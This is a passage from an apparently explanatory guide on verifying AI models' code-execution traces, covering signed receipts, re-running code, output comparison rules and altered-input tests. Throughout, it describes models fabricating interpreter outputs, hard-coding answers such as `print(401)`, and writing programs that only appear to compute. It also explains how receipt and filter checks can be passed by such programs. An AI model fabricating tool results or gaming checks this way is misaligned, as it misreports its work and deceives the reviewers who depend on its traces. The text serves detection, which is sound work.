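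Hu and colleagues tested this by taking valid receipts and swapping one element at a time, such as the claim, the evidence or the version of a source. Their verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. They compared this with keeping a citation and an execution log side by side, linked by a shared run number. When they moved a claim to a different receipt, the shared run number exposed the change in 29 of 128 cases, and the combined hash exposed it in 127. A run number in a spreadsheet of evaluation results is therefore fairly weak evidence that a particular answer came from a particular execution.

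Hu and colleagues mainly tested their method on claims about documents, but it should carry over to code, with the output block as the evidence. The combined hash uses no secret key, so someone who can replace both the events and the receipt can compute a new hash that matches. Basu's method does not have this weakness. Hu and colleagues assume that the harness and its logger are trustworthy, and suggest a safeguard such as a signed log where they may not be. The two methods could work together if the harness signed the combined hash with a key.

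### Proofs that a model produced a text

Cryptographers have developed another kind of evidence, zero-knowledge proofs of model inference, which let someone confirm that a particular model produced a particular text without rerunning the model. Basu objects that one recent system takes minutes per query, which is too slow for an assistant.

Even a fast proof would establish only that the model wrote the output. When a model invents an output block containing 401, it calculates those tokens from its weights in the normal way, so the proof would still be valid. Such a proof could help a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model. Establishing that Python ran the loop requires a record from the software that runs Python.

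Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, similarly distinguish evidence that a system is trustworthy from evidence that it did something. They describe an industrial control system that passes all its integrity checks and then receives a command to change a setting. The affected service fails to restart, but the operator gets a confirmation because the system sent the command successfully. Like xkumakichi's document, theirs is an individual proposal, not a standard, and it expired in October 2026.

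### When only the provider holds the log

Users of a commercial service usually cannot see its execution log. They can request the complete reply, including the tool results that some services leave out by default, and save it before copying anything into a document. Tool results in separate blocks are good evidence that the model did not fabricate them, but the user still has to trust the provider. That trust is usually reasonable for everyday work, but less so when a company publishes benchmark results for its own model.

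A signature from the provider does not remove this need for trust. xkumakichi points out that the party that ran the tool could sign a fabricated receipt, and proposes that the caller also sign the same record. Before signing, the caller should check that the record names the right tool and that the input hash matches the task it delegated. Neither side can then change the record without invalidating the other's signature.

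The second signature doesn't show that the caller saw the code run, and two parties working together could sign a false record. With a built-in interpreter, the user also can't independently confirm which program ran. They can confirm which counting problem they sent, but the model writes the program on the provider's machines.

Morrow and Sogomonian set two conditions for a log that a system keeps of its own actions. The system must not be able to change entries after writing them, and the reviewer must get the verification key through an independent channel. A provider could meet the first condition by submitting its receipts to an outside log as it creates them. This would prevent it from changing a receipt after a dispute arises, but not from submitting a false one.

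A user with no log can also test the interpreter directly. O'Brien and colleagues describe a WildChat user who tried to find out whether an assistant's claimed output came from an interpreter. A good test asks for something that the user can verify but the model cannot easily predict. For the counting problem, the user could supply a random string and ask the program to append its count to the string and print the SHA-256 hash of the result. The user can then calculate the same hash on another machine. A correct hash is strong evidence that some code ran, because guessing 256 bits is practically impossible and calculating them in prose would take a very long series of exact steps. But the model could have worked out the count, 401, without running code and used the interpreter only for the hash.

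When the harness does not control the tool calls, Basu recommends repeating the computation. A repeat run can confirm the result, but not that the original run took place.

### A valid receipt for `print(401)`

Suppose the model answers the counting problem with the program `print(401)`. The harness runs it, hashes the program and its output, and signs a receipt. The call is in the log, the program and output match the trace, and the run ended normally. The receipt is valid because Python did execute this program and print this number, but a receipt for `print(467)` would be equally valid.

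Hu and colleagues measured the effect of treating a valid receipt as proof of a claim. Human reviewers judged 384 pairs of a claim and a cited passage, deciding whether the passage supported the claim. A rule that accepted every claim with a valid receipt accepted 93.75% of those the reviewers had judged unsupported. The rate would be different for programs, but the same problem applies because the verifier compares hashes and positions without evaluating what the text means. The hash of the input does establish which program ran, so a reviewer who sees `print(401)` in the log can be sure that the number came from that line and not from a loop.

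## Re-running the code and comparing the output

Anyone who has a trace can execute its code again and compare the result with the output block. This check, called a *re-run*, requires neither a log nor help from whoever produced the trace. Here is a solution to the counting problem as an example.

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1000):
    if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 15 != 0:
        count += 1
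print(count)
```

```
401
```

> The loop found 401 such integers, so the answer is `\boxed{401}`.

The re-run prints 400, because the loop stops at 999 and misses 1000. Suppose the model had calculated 333 + 200 − 132 = 401 without running anything, and typed 401 as the loop's output. That output is then fabricated, although the final answer is correct. A very careful reader might notice the mismatch by tracing the loop by hand. Otherwise, only a re-run or the execution log would reveal it.

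The re-run doesn't show where the 401 came from. The model might have run an earlier version with `range(1, 1001)`, received a genuine 401, and then shown a different program. An execution log would show whether this happened. Even without one, the reviewer knows that the program shown did not print this output, which is enough to reject the trace.

### The procedure

1. Extract the code blocks in order, each with its output block. Keep the blocks that failed, because they may have set variables before they stopped.
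2. Restore the shared state. If the original interpreter kept variables between calls, run all the blocks in one Python process. If it started afresh each time, use a new process for each block.
3. Install the same versions of Python and its libraries, and set the same random seeds.
4. Set limits on time and memory.
5. Run the code in isolation, in a container or virtual machine without network access or any of the reviewer's own files.
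6. Compare each result with its output block.

Re-running code can make a fabricated output look genuine if the checker wrongly assumes that blocks share state. Suppose the first block runs the counting loop and the second contains only `print(count)`. In a shared process the second block prints 401, but in a fresh one it stops with an error because `count` doesn't exist. If the original harness started a new process for every block, a 401 under the second block cannot be genuine, yet a re-run in a shared process would reproduce it. Notebooks can cause similar confusion because they display the value of a block's last line even without `print`, while an ordinary script displays nothing.

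A seed fixes the starting point of a random number generator, so it gives the same sequence each time. Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate generators, so a program that uses both must seed each one. Even with the same seed, a new version of the library may produce different numbers.

The time limit should be at least as long as the original one. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave short Python functions five seconds. They checked by hand the 11 programs that timed out, and all 11 contained infinite loops. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran programs that models had written for harder, algorithmic tasks. Timeouts made up about 9% of failed runs overall, but 32% for programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these programs were probably only slow,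 so a reviewer should try a longer limit before drawing a conclusion from a timeout.

Benchmark designers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing code that is easy to re-run, but someone reviewing mathematical solutions has to work with whatever code they contain. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models can predict what a function returns, kept only functions that finished within two seconds and had no imports, randomness or floating-point operations. It also tried to remove functions whose result depended on the order of a set.

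### Comparison rules

When the outputs differ, the test is whether a genuine run of the code could have printed the text in the output block. This is stricter than checking whether the values are close. In Python, `print(1/3)` prints 0.3333333333333333, so a trace that shows 0.33 fails the test even though the value is correct to two decimal places.

| Kind of result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exact integers | Every digit must agree. |
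| Floating-point numbers | The values must agree within a stated tolerance. A rounded value is acceptable only if the program rounds it. |
| Symbolic expressions | Their difference must simplify to zero, or they must agree at many test values. |
| Unordered collections | The elements must agree, including repeats, in any order. If the program sorts them, the order must agree too. |
| Random results | With a known seed, the results must agree exactly. Without one, the value shown must be plausible given many repeat runs. |
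| Dates and running times | Ignore them and compare the rest of the output. |
| Error messages | The type of error must agree. File paths and memory addresses may differ. |

Integers need to stay integers during the comparison. Converting integers above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) to floating-point numbers can lose digits, so two different integers may look equal.

Floating-point results can differ in their last digits because another processor or library version adds the numbers in a different order. A common test accepts two values *a* and *b* if

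|*a* − *b*| ≤ max(*r* × max(|*a*|, |*b*|), *t*)

Here *r* is a relative tolerance, and *t* is a small absolute tolerance for values near zero. For ordinary calculations, *r* = 10⁻⁹ and *t* = 10⁻¹² are reasonable, and the reviewer should choose them before seeing the results. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, but they were grading models' predictions of what code prints. A reviewer looking for fabrication needs a tighter tolerance, because a model can often work out the first few digits of a number in prose.

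Comparing values instead of text can also hide evidence. Spiess and colleagues interpreted each predicted output as a Python value so that differences in quotation marks and spacing did not matter. That works for measuring whether a model understands a program. But Python treats 401 and 401.0 as equal even though it prints them differently, and a program that counts whole numbers would not print 401.0. It is better to compare the text first, and the values only if the text differs.

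To compare two symbolic expressions, the reviewer can use algebra software to subtract one from the other and simplify the result. For example, the difference between (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 simplifies to zero. The software sometimes fails to simplify a difference that is zero, so the reviewer should also substitute numbers into both expressions. These should include negative numbers, because expressions such as √(*x*²) and *x* agree at 2 but not at −2.

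Checking a random result without a seed requires some statistics. Suppose a program estimates the answer to the counting problem by drawing 10,000 integers from 1 to 1000 at random, finding the share that qualifies and multiplying it by 1000. The standard error is 1000 × √(0.401 × 0.599 / 10,000), or about 4.9, so most runs print something between 391 and 411. An output block with 396 is plausible, but 430 is almost six standard errors from 401, so chance is a very poor explanation.

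### Classifying the result

A re-run can end in four ways:

- a match, where the new output agrees with the output block;
- a harmless difference, which the environment explains, such as the order of a set or the sixteenth digit of a decimal;
- a contradiction, where the code could not have printed what the trace shows, such as 401 from the loop that stops at 999;
- a result that the reviewer cannot repeat, for example because the program reads a missing file or a web page that has since changed.

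Errors can belong to either of the last two groups. If the program stops because a library is missing, the original machine may well have had it, so the reviewer has learned nothing about the output. If it stops because it divides by zero using only numbers written in the program, it would have stopped on any machine. A trace that shows a result from after that line contradicts its own code, as does one that shows output from code after an infinite loop.

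It is useful to check whether the re-run code crashes, because models often miss errors when predicting output. Spiess and colleagues gave models functions with inputs that caused errors and asked for the output. GPT-5.2 identified the error in 15% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. When the prompt mentioned that code might raise an exception, the rates rose to 81% and 98%. A model that makes up the output of its own program usually has no such reminder, so it may well invent a normal result for a program that would have crashed.

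### Why a match does not prove execution

If re-running the code contradicts an output block, this is strong evidence that the block is not genuine, provided the reviewer has reconstructed the environment properly. A match is often much weaker evidence that the block is genuine, because a model may have predicted the output correctly without running the code.

Models have quickly become better at predicting what code will output. In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the results of functions of 3 to 13 lines with 63% accuracy, or 81% if it reasoned in writing first. By 2026, Spiess and colleagues measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on most of the same functions. When they tested each function with ten changed inputs, GPT-5.2 dropped to 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and got all ten right for 97% of the functions. GPT-5.2 may have been trained on the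 public benchmark, but its default settings may also have lowered its score, since the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 97% on the changed inputs. At least one model, then, could invent outputs for nearly all these short functions that a re-run wouldn't expose, because they would be correct.

A model may also compute the number itself without showing any working in the trace. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that frontier models can do tasks that take people minutes without writing out any reasoning. So a trace with only a program and a correct number doesn't show that Python produced the number.

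*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* tested four reasoning models, which predicted most results correctly but gave 503 wrong predictions on ordinary inputs and 921 on an equal number of edge cases, such as empty lists and very large values. Nearly half of these mistakes were computation errors. For example, Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100. Claude followed one program's rules correctly at first, then made up the large numbers later in the list. In another case, Claude could not work out an MD5 hash.

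The output of longer code was not significantly harder for the models to predict. The programs they got wrong even had simpler branching, on average, than those they got right. A reviewer therefore can't judge how predictable a program's output is from how complicated the program looks.

Tong and colleagues came closest to testing fabrication itself. They had six models write a program for each problem and then simulate it in prose to get an answer. They also ran the same program in Python. On 40 kinds of algorithmic task, simulation gave the right answer in 17.4% of cases and execution in 48.8%. Only execution was right in 33.1% of cases, and both were right in about 16%. So when the program was correct, the model's simulation agreed with it only about a third of the time.

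The six models were mostly small or old. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.4 scored 41% by simulation and 54% by execution, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% and 78%. These gaps are clearly smaller than those of the six models, though they are rough because the number of scored answers differed between the two methods.

Developers also have a reason to train models to simulate code, since running programs at scale is expensive. Maimon and colleagues trained CWM, an open coding model, on explanations of real program runs and rewarded it for correct predictions. It then predicted the output of its own competition programs with 80–87% accuracy, compared with 58–69% for the original model. Fabrications by such a model would be harder to catch by re-running the code.

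The strength of a match as evidence depends on *s*, the probability that a fabricated output would match the real one. A genuine output matches nearly every time, so a match multiplies the odds that the output is genuine by about 1/*s*. Suppose 10 of every 100 output blocks in a batch are fabricated. If *s* is 0.98, about the best result for ordinary inputs in the 2025 study, an average of 9.8 fabricated blocks will match along with the 90 genuine ones. Fabrications then make up 9.8% of the matching blocks, so the re-run has barely reduced their share. If *s* is 0.32, as in the experiment with six models, the share falls to about 3.4%.

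### Outputs that are hard to invent

A match is more informative when the code involves a long chain of exact steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and every step depends on the one before, the probability that it gets all *n* right is roughly *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 196, that is 14%.

Measurements generally support this, though not for every model. Spiess and colleagues counted how often a program tested a condition in a loop or branch. Average accuracy across 14 models fell from 59% on programs that ran at most one such test to 34% on programs that ran more than 27. Most of the 14 models were small, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), models also succeeded less often on tasks where an ordinary program took longer to run. Models can lose their place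 in a loop. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) found that the accuracy of non-reasoning models fell by 4 to 11 percentage points when they were no longer given the iteration counter.

A long loop helps only if there is no shortcut to its result. The counting loop has one, since 333 + 200 − 132 gives the count directly. Printing the sum of the qualifying integers instead wouldn't fix this, because a similar formula gives 201,003 in a few lines.

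Large numbers are harder to fabricate correctly, even when the program has few steps. On three simple arithmetic tasks used by Tong and colleagues, models scored 47% when they simulated the code and 86% when they ran it. Maimon and colleagues also name large multiplications and logarithms as the main weakness of their trained models.

Hashes combine both difficulties and have no known shortcut. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested whether a model could compute an MD5 hash by hand. They split the procedure's 64 rounds into 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. The open model gpt-oss-120b got the hash right in 21 of the 34 runs it completed with one provider. In another 71 runs it never produced a hash. Exact tools did the arithmetic in this test, but Pai and Xian also report that the model could compute a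 hash when a second copy of the model replaced those tools. A correct hash is therefore very strong evidence that the code was run, but not quite proof.

The input must be unusual, because a model may have memorised the hashes of common strings. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives "hello" as an example.

Someone who sets the task can improve on the test with a hashed random string, which did not show that code had done the counting. The program could print a hash of the whole list as well as its length:

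```python
import hashlib
found = [n for n in range(1, 1001)
         if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 15 != 0]
print(len(found))
print(hashlib.sha256(str(found).encode()).hexdigest())
```

A model could still guess the first line, but it would have to get all 401 integers and the hash calculation right to produce the correct second line without running the code. If it stopped at 999 by mistake, the hash would be different. With existing traces, the reviewer can't add such a line and has to work with whatever the program printed.

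## Testing whether the program computes the answer or merely contains it

The program `print(401)` passes every check so far, although it counts nothing. Its 401 is a *hard-coded value*, an answer or intermediate result that the model typed into the program instead of having the program compute it.

### Answers copied from a reference solution

Toshniwal and colleagues found hard-coded answers while building OpenMathInstruct-1 in 2024. Their model reached the right answer at least once in 224 attempts for 80.1% of the MATH training problems, a share they call coverage. To raise coverage, they put each worked prose solution from MATH into the prompt and asked the model for a version with code, so in theory it only had to translate.

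Coverage rose considerably, but many of the new solutions were shortcuts. The crudest was `print(ANSWER)`, where ANSWER was the number from the worked solution. Others were less obvious. One problem describes when a couple's four children were born and asks for the age of the youngest. The worked solution gives the ages as 15, 14, 10 and 8. The model's program stored these ages in a variable at the start, then did some improvised calculations with them. A search for programs that print a single typed number would miss this one. Toshniwal and colleagues found the shortcuts hard to filter out because they took so many forms.

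The researchers instead had a model rewrite the worked solutions with letters in place of the calculated numbers, so that the prompt would explain the method without containing a result to copy. For the counting problem, "there are 333 multiples of 3 up to 1000" would become "there are M multiples of 3 up to 1000". The model wrote eight masked versions of each solution. The researchers discarded versions that differed greatly in length from the original or still contained the final answer, and preferred those with fewer numbers left in them.

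Coverage with masked solutions was 85.9%, again after 224 attempts per problem. Copying the final answer can't explain this gain, since the prompt no longer contained it. But coverage depends only on final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the additional programs were sound.

Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*. Their system, Caco, generates programs first, then has a model turn each program into a word problem with a prose solution. When the model wrote the problem and solution together, the solutions were often poor or wrong, perhaps because the model relied on the code in front of it. They now give the model only the problem when it writes the solution.

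A reviewer should find out whether the model could see the answer, for example in the prompt or in a file its code could open. If it could, hard-coding is much more likely. But hiding the answer doesn't rule out hard-coding, because a model may remember the answer to a well-known problem from its training, or calculate 333 + 200 − 132 without showing any working, and then type the result into a program.

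### Tracing a printed value to its source

A reviewer can look for hard-coded values without running the program by tracing the printed value backwards. In the sound solution to the counting problem, the program prints `count`, which starts at 0 and grows by 1 whenever *n* passes a test involving 3, 5 and 15, as *n* runs from 1 to 1000. Every number either comes from the problem or is needed to count.

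The program `print(333 + 200 - 2 * 66)` also prints 401, but it uses 333, 200 and 66, which do not appear in the problem. Unless they are explained elsewhere in the trace, these numbers are hard-coded.

A language model can do this tracing for large numbers of programs. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers, and GPT-5.4-mini checked their scripts for statistical results that had been typed in rather than calculated from the data. It classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean, though the 42 may include runs with missing or incomplete scripts. The clean runs had a higher average reproduction grade (3.03 versus 2.55), so there is no sign that hard-coding inflated the grades, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

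Some programs calculate an answer that has nothing to do with the problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) reports 1,843 hard-coded numbers in model-written programs, which a search for typed values can find. It also reports 792 methods that calculated an answer from the question's number. A typical one multiplied that number by 97, added 13, scrambled the result in a short loop and returned it, without using the content of the question.

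A search for typed answers misses programs that scramble the question number into an answer, because they do compute something. A search for repeated answers misses them too, because every question gets a different one. Final-answer grading would catch nearly all of them, since a scrambled number is very unlikely to be right. Without a reference answer, the reviewer has to notice that the value depends only on the question number. Comments in the code are not much help, since only 16.1% of the non-attempts in the study were placeholders that a comment acknowledged.

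### Filters that developers use on training data

Tracing every value takes time, so developers who filter large collections of programs often use simpler rules. In Caco, each program stores the problem's quantities as named inputs and passes them to a function. The filter converts the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation that shows which variables each expression uses. It rejects programs that declare an input without using it.

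*ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) uses a rule that needs no special format. If the problem contains *k* numbers, the program has to use at least min(2, *k*) of them. The counting problem contains 1, 1000, 3, 5 and 15, so *k* is 5 and the program has to use at least two. The filter also rejects any program that directly returns a number written into the code. The prompt already tells the model not to hard-code the answer, but the rules are still useful because a model may ignore that instruction.

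`print(401)` fails both of the rules in ACED, but a program can meet all these requirements and still contain its answer:

```python
first, last = 1, 1000
a, b, c = 3, 5, 15
total = 0
for n in range(first, last + 1):
    if (n % a == 0 or n % b == 0) and n % c != 0:
        total += 1
total = 401
print(total)
```

This program uses every quantity in the problem and runs a real loop, but the second-last line discards the count and sets the printed value to a hard-coded number. Someone who traces the printed value backwards will see this immediately, but a rule that only checks whether the quantities appear will miss it.

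The rules also can't establish that a program calculates the right quantity. On a set of 1,319 school word problems, the final version of ACED with 16 programs per problem replaced six correct answers with wrong ones. Lu and colleagues examined all six and found that the programs had correctly calculated the wrong quantity. In one problem, which asked for a remaining distance, all 16 programs subtracted one day of driving instead of four.

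Length is an even rougher guide. Lin and colleagues require at least six lines of code, excluding comments, to avoid trivial programs. This rule would reject the sound loop for the counting problem, which has five lines, and accept the program above, which has eight. Losing some good short programs does little harm when building a dataset from 5.3 million candidates, but a length rule is of little use to a reviewer judging a single trace.

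*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses limits on line count and syntax-tree depth to remove code that the solution did not need. Its method of creating training data makes hard-coding easy. A teacher model receives a complete solution in prose and replaces the difficult calculations with programs and simulated outputs. The system then runs each program and replaces the simulated output with the real one, but if the teacher typed the known result into the program, the real output will be the same number.

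Their reward for reinforcement learning doesn't discourage hard-coding either. A correct answer earns 1 point, and if the solution called the interpreter *N* times, it earns an additional

min(*R*, α + β*N*)

where *R* is the maximum bonus, α is a base amount and β is the amount for each call. The bonus doesn't depend on what the code does. A correct solution that runs `print(401)` therefore earns as much as one that runs the loop, and running `print(401)` twice can earn more.

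Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, tried to measure whether the code contributes anything. They won a mathematics competition for AI systems, and trained their models partly on solutions with code. In the first batch of 1.2 million solutions, the code was often irrelevant or only repeated calculations from the prose. They had a language model label each code block in two ways:

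- as a new calculation or a verification of earlier steps;
- as significant, moderate or trivial, depending on how easily a few lines of prose could replace it.

They kept a solution if it had at least one block that was both new and significant, or if more than half of its blocks were new and moderate. They also removed solutions with wrong answers, no code or more than two code blocks. Only about 15,000 solutions remained.

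The two labels were dropped for the next batch, which came from a stronger model, because filtering by them made the trained model worse. This concerns which examples are good for training, so it doesn't show that the labels were inaccurate. But the labels aren't quite what a reviewer needs. If a model works out 401 in prose and then confirms it with the counting loop, the loop counts as verification, and the filter might discard the solution even though a reviewer would consider the loop good evidence for the answer.

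### The altered-input test

All these rules examine the text of the program. The *altered-input test* examines what the program does when the problem changes.

1. List the quantities in the problem and find each of them in the program. They may have a different form, such as 1001 for a limit of 1000 in Python's `range`.
2. Choose new values, and work out the new correct answer before running anything.
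3. Make the same change in the program and leave everything else as it is.
4. Run the program and compare its result with the new answer.

Suppose the counting problem asks about the integers from 1 to 2000 instead of 1000. There are 666 multiples of 3, 400 multiples of 5 and 133 multiples of 15, so the answer is 666 + 400 − 2 × 133 = 800.

| Program | Result for 1000 | Result for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
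| The counting loop | 401 | 800 |
| `print(401)` | 401 | 401 |
| `print(333 + 200 - 2 * 66)` | 401 | 401 |
| The loop followed by `total = 401` | 401 | 401 |
| `print(2 * 1000 // 5 + 1)` | 401 | 801 |

Only the counting loop gives the correct answer both times. The next three programs print 401 whatever the limit is, and two of them don't contain the limit at all.

The last program's output does change when the limit changes. Six of every 15 consecutive integers qualify, or two fifths. The program takes two fifths of the limit, rounds down (`//` in Python) and adds 1, which happens to give the right number for 1000. A search for typed-in answers would not flag this program, because it calculates its result from the limit.

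A real program from OpenMathInstruct-1 also fails this test, the one that found the ratio of two squares' perimeters by picking the fraction closest to the ratio of their areas. The program uses both numbers from the problem, 25 and 36, so it would satisfy ACED's quantity rule. If the area ratio is changed to 16:49, the correct perimeter ratio is 4:7. But 4/7 is not among the five fractions the model typed in, and the program still picks 5/6.

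The reviewer should change the original program rather than ask the model to solve the altered problem. A model that typed 401 for the first problem might well write a proper loop for the second, which would be evidence about the model's ability but not about the trace under review.

### Invented tables

The idea of testing programs in this way is older than large language models. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, worked on questions about Wikipedia tables. They had the correct answer to each question but not the program that should produce it, so their system searched for every short program that returned the answer. It found about 25,000 per question on average. Many were "spurious", meaning they gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

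In one example, a table lists an athlete's competitions, and the question asks where the athlete last finished first. The answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the last row with a first-place finish and returns its location. A spurious program picks the row with the longest time, which also happens to be for Thailand.

To separate correct programs from spurious ones, Pasupat and Liang created new tables by redrawing the cells within each column. They kept sorted columns in order and made sure that everything mentioned in the question still appeared. On the first new table, the correct answer was China. One spurious program returned Germany, which showed it was wrong. Another returned China by coincidence, but it also returned China on the second table, where the correct answer was Finland.

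They generated 30 such tables for each question and had crowd workers answer the question for five of them. These answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. Perfectly accurate answers would have ruled out 98.3%.

Pasupat and Liang selected the five tables that best divided the candidate programs into groups with different results. With accurate answers, this left a single group of equivalent programs for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% when they picked five tables at random.

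A reviewer of a single trace can apply the same principle by thinking of likely mistakes and choosing values that would reveal them. For example, a loop that stops one integer too early gives the wrong count only if the last integer qualifies. Changing the limit to 2000 reveals this mistake because 2000 is a multiple of 5 but not of 15, while changing it to 1001 doesn't because 1001 is not a multiple of 3 or 5.

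### How many alterations are enough

A wrong program can agree with the correct answer on an altered problem by chance. Let *q* be the probability that this happens for one alteration. If the reviewer makes *k* alterations and the chance of agreement is independent each time, the program survives all of them with probability

*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*ᵏ

Changing the limit once is almost always enough to expose `print(401)`, because only the limits 1000 and 1001 give a count of 401. If the answer is yes or no, a hard-coded "yes" might still be correct half the time. At that rate, it would have about a 3% chance of passing five alterations and less than a 1% chance of passing seven.

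The program that takes two fifths of the limit is in between. Whether its answer is right depends on the remainder when the limit is divided by 15, and it is right for 7 of the 15 possible remainders. For a limit chosen at random, *q* is therefore 7/15, or about 0.47. The program passes one alteration nearly half the time, three 10% of the time, and five 2% of the time.

The calculation fails if the alterations are too similar. If the reviewer tries limits of 1015, 1030 and 1045, the two-fifths program gets them all right, because each leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 15, as 1000 does. Adding more limits with the same remainder would not strengthen the test. It is better to vary the size and type of the values and to include extreme cases. With a limit of 2, for example, no integer qualifies, but the program prints 1.

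### Who supplies the new answers

The test needs a correct answer for each altered problem, which the original reference answer doesn't provide. For some problems, the reviewer can choose values small enough to work out by hand. For example, if the limit is 5, only 3 and 5 qualify, so the program should print 2. Small cases are quick to check, but they may not reveal failures that occur only on large inputs, such as running out of time.

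For larger values, the reviewer can write a program or use a formula, which must also be correct. *RePro* (2026) describes a system that rewrites benchmark problems and generates a program to solve each new version. Some of the programs crashed, for example because they applied a mathematical function to a value outside its domain. Others ran without crashing but returned a wrong answer. The reviewer should at least check that their own program reproduces the known answers to the original problem and a few small cases before using it as a reference.

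People also make mistakes. Pasupat and Liang used 177 questions for which at least two crowd workers had agreed on the answer for the original table. The workers' answers for the invented tables eliminated every program in 11.3% of these questions and the correct group in 9%. Some workers gave wrong answers or understood the question differently, and some invented tables made no sense, for instance because they gave someone a date of death before their date of birth. The 92.1% figure comes from the remaining questions.

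Pasupat and Liang also tried keeping programs that disagreed with the workers on one table. The share of questions left with no programs fell to 3%, but the workers' answers then ruled out only 78% of the spurious programs. This suggests that a reviewer should recheck the new answer before rejecting a trace over a single failed alteration.

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, avoid the need for new answers by letting the programs vote. They take many programs that all gave the right answer to the original question and run them on other inputs. For each input, they treat the most common result as correct. The score of program *i* is

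*s*ᵢ = (number of inputs on which it gives the most common result) / (total number of inputs)

Lee and colleagues tested this on a task in which programs decide whether a sentence about a picture is true. They labelled the programs for 30 sentences by hand. Flagging every program that disagreed with the majority at least once caught 82% of the spurious programs, and about 99% of the flagged programs were spurious. Flagging only programs with a score below 0.8 caught 40% of the spurious ones.

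The vote goes wrong if most programs share a mistake. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the majority agreed with a program that checked for at least two. The programs that correctly checked for exactly two scored only 0.62. Lee and colleagues also point out that voting doesn't help when there are too few programs.

A reviewer can use voting on mathematical traces if there are several solutions to the same problem. If eight out of ten programs are counting loops, they will agree on 800 for a limit of 2000, and `print(401)` will stand out. Voting is riskier on hard problems, because most of the solutions with the right answer may be flawed. It can also fail when programs share an error. In two of the six mistakes in ACED, all 16 programs made the same error, so a vote on an altered problem would probably have confirmed it.

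A reviewer can sometimes predict how the answer should change when the input changes, without knowing the answer itself. Software testers call testing a program against such a prediction metamorphic testing. In the counting problem, raising the limit by 15 must raise the count by 6. `print(401)` fails this check because its output doesn't change, but the two-fifths program passes because two fifths of 15 is 6. Metamorphic testing can therefore find answers that the model typed in with little effort from the reviewer, but it is less reliable for finding wrong methods.

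### Constants worked out in the text

A solution can be sound even if its program contains hard-coded numbers. Suppose the model calculates in prose that 1000 divided by 3 is 333 with a remainder of 1, so there are 333 multiples of 3. It does the same for 5 and 15, then runs `print(333 + 200 - 2 * 66)`. The program still prints 401 if the limit in the problem changes to 2000, but the trace as a whole is sound because the model derived the counts in prose and used Python only for the final arithmetic.

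In such a case, the reviewer should apply the change to the text as well. The same reasoning with a limit of 2000 gives 666, 400 and 133, and putting these numbers into the program gives 800. The method is correct, but the program is evidence only for the final addition and subtraction, so the reviewer has to check the three divisions separately. If the trace doesn't show how the three numbers were derived, nothing in it supports them, even though they are correct.

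Constants can also come from an earlier program. Toshniwal and colleagues show a solution in which one program finds the roots of a quadratic equation, −5/2 and 1, and a second program calculates the answer with those roots typed in. A reviewer who looks only at the second program might think that the model hard-coded the roots without computing them. To test the solution on an altered problem, the reviewer changes the equation in the first program, runs it, and copies the new roots into the second.

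Other constants are general knowledge, such as the 7 days in a week or the value of π. A program doesn't need to calculate these, and they shouldn't change when the quantities in the problem do.

An alteration can also make a sound program fail. The formula 1000 // 3 + 1000 // 5 − 2 × (1000 // 15) works because the multiples of 15 are exactly the numbers divisible by both 3 and 5. Suppose the reviewer changes 3 to 4 and leaves the rest. The problem now asks for integers divisible by 4 or 5 but not by 15, and the correct answer is 334. The altered formula gives 318 because the numbers divisible by both 4 and 5 are the multiples of 20, not 15.

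The reviewer can avoid this by changing only the limit, or by changing the three divisors together, for example to 4, 7 and 28. If a program passes when the limit changes but fails when a single divisor changes, the reviewer should find out why before calling the program spurious.

### Problems with nothing to alter

When a problem has no obvious quantity to change, the reviewer can change the condition instead. For example, the smallest positive integer that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways is 1729, a famous answer that a model could easily type from memory. With squares in place of cubes, the answer is 50, which is 1 + 49 and also 25 + 25. A program that searches for the number needs only a small edit to find 50, whereas `print(1729)` contains no search to edit.

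This takes more judgement than replacing 1000 with 2000. If the edit is large, the reviewer is in effect writing a new program, and its success is not evidence about the old one. A search written specifically for cubes may also be hard to adapt even though it is correct.

When no reasonable alteration exists, the reviewer can trace the printed value back through the code, or delete a suspicious constant and see whether the program still produces the result. For example, a program might search through thousands of integers but test each one with `n == 1729`, so it can't identify the answer without the typed number. If the origin of a value remains unclear, the reviewer can solve the problem by another method. That can confirm that 1729 is correct, but the program in the trace still doesn't count as evidence for it.

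## Judging whether the output supports the conclusion

The last sentence of a trace can go beyond what the program's result establishes, even if the program runs, prints the output shown in the trace and calculates its result from the problem. To check for this, the reviewer can state in one sentence what the result establishes and compare that with what the problem requires.

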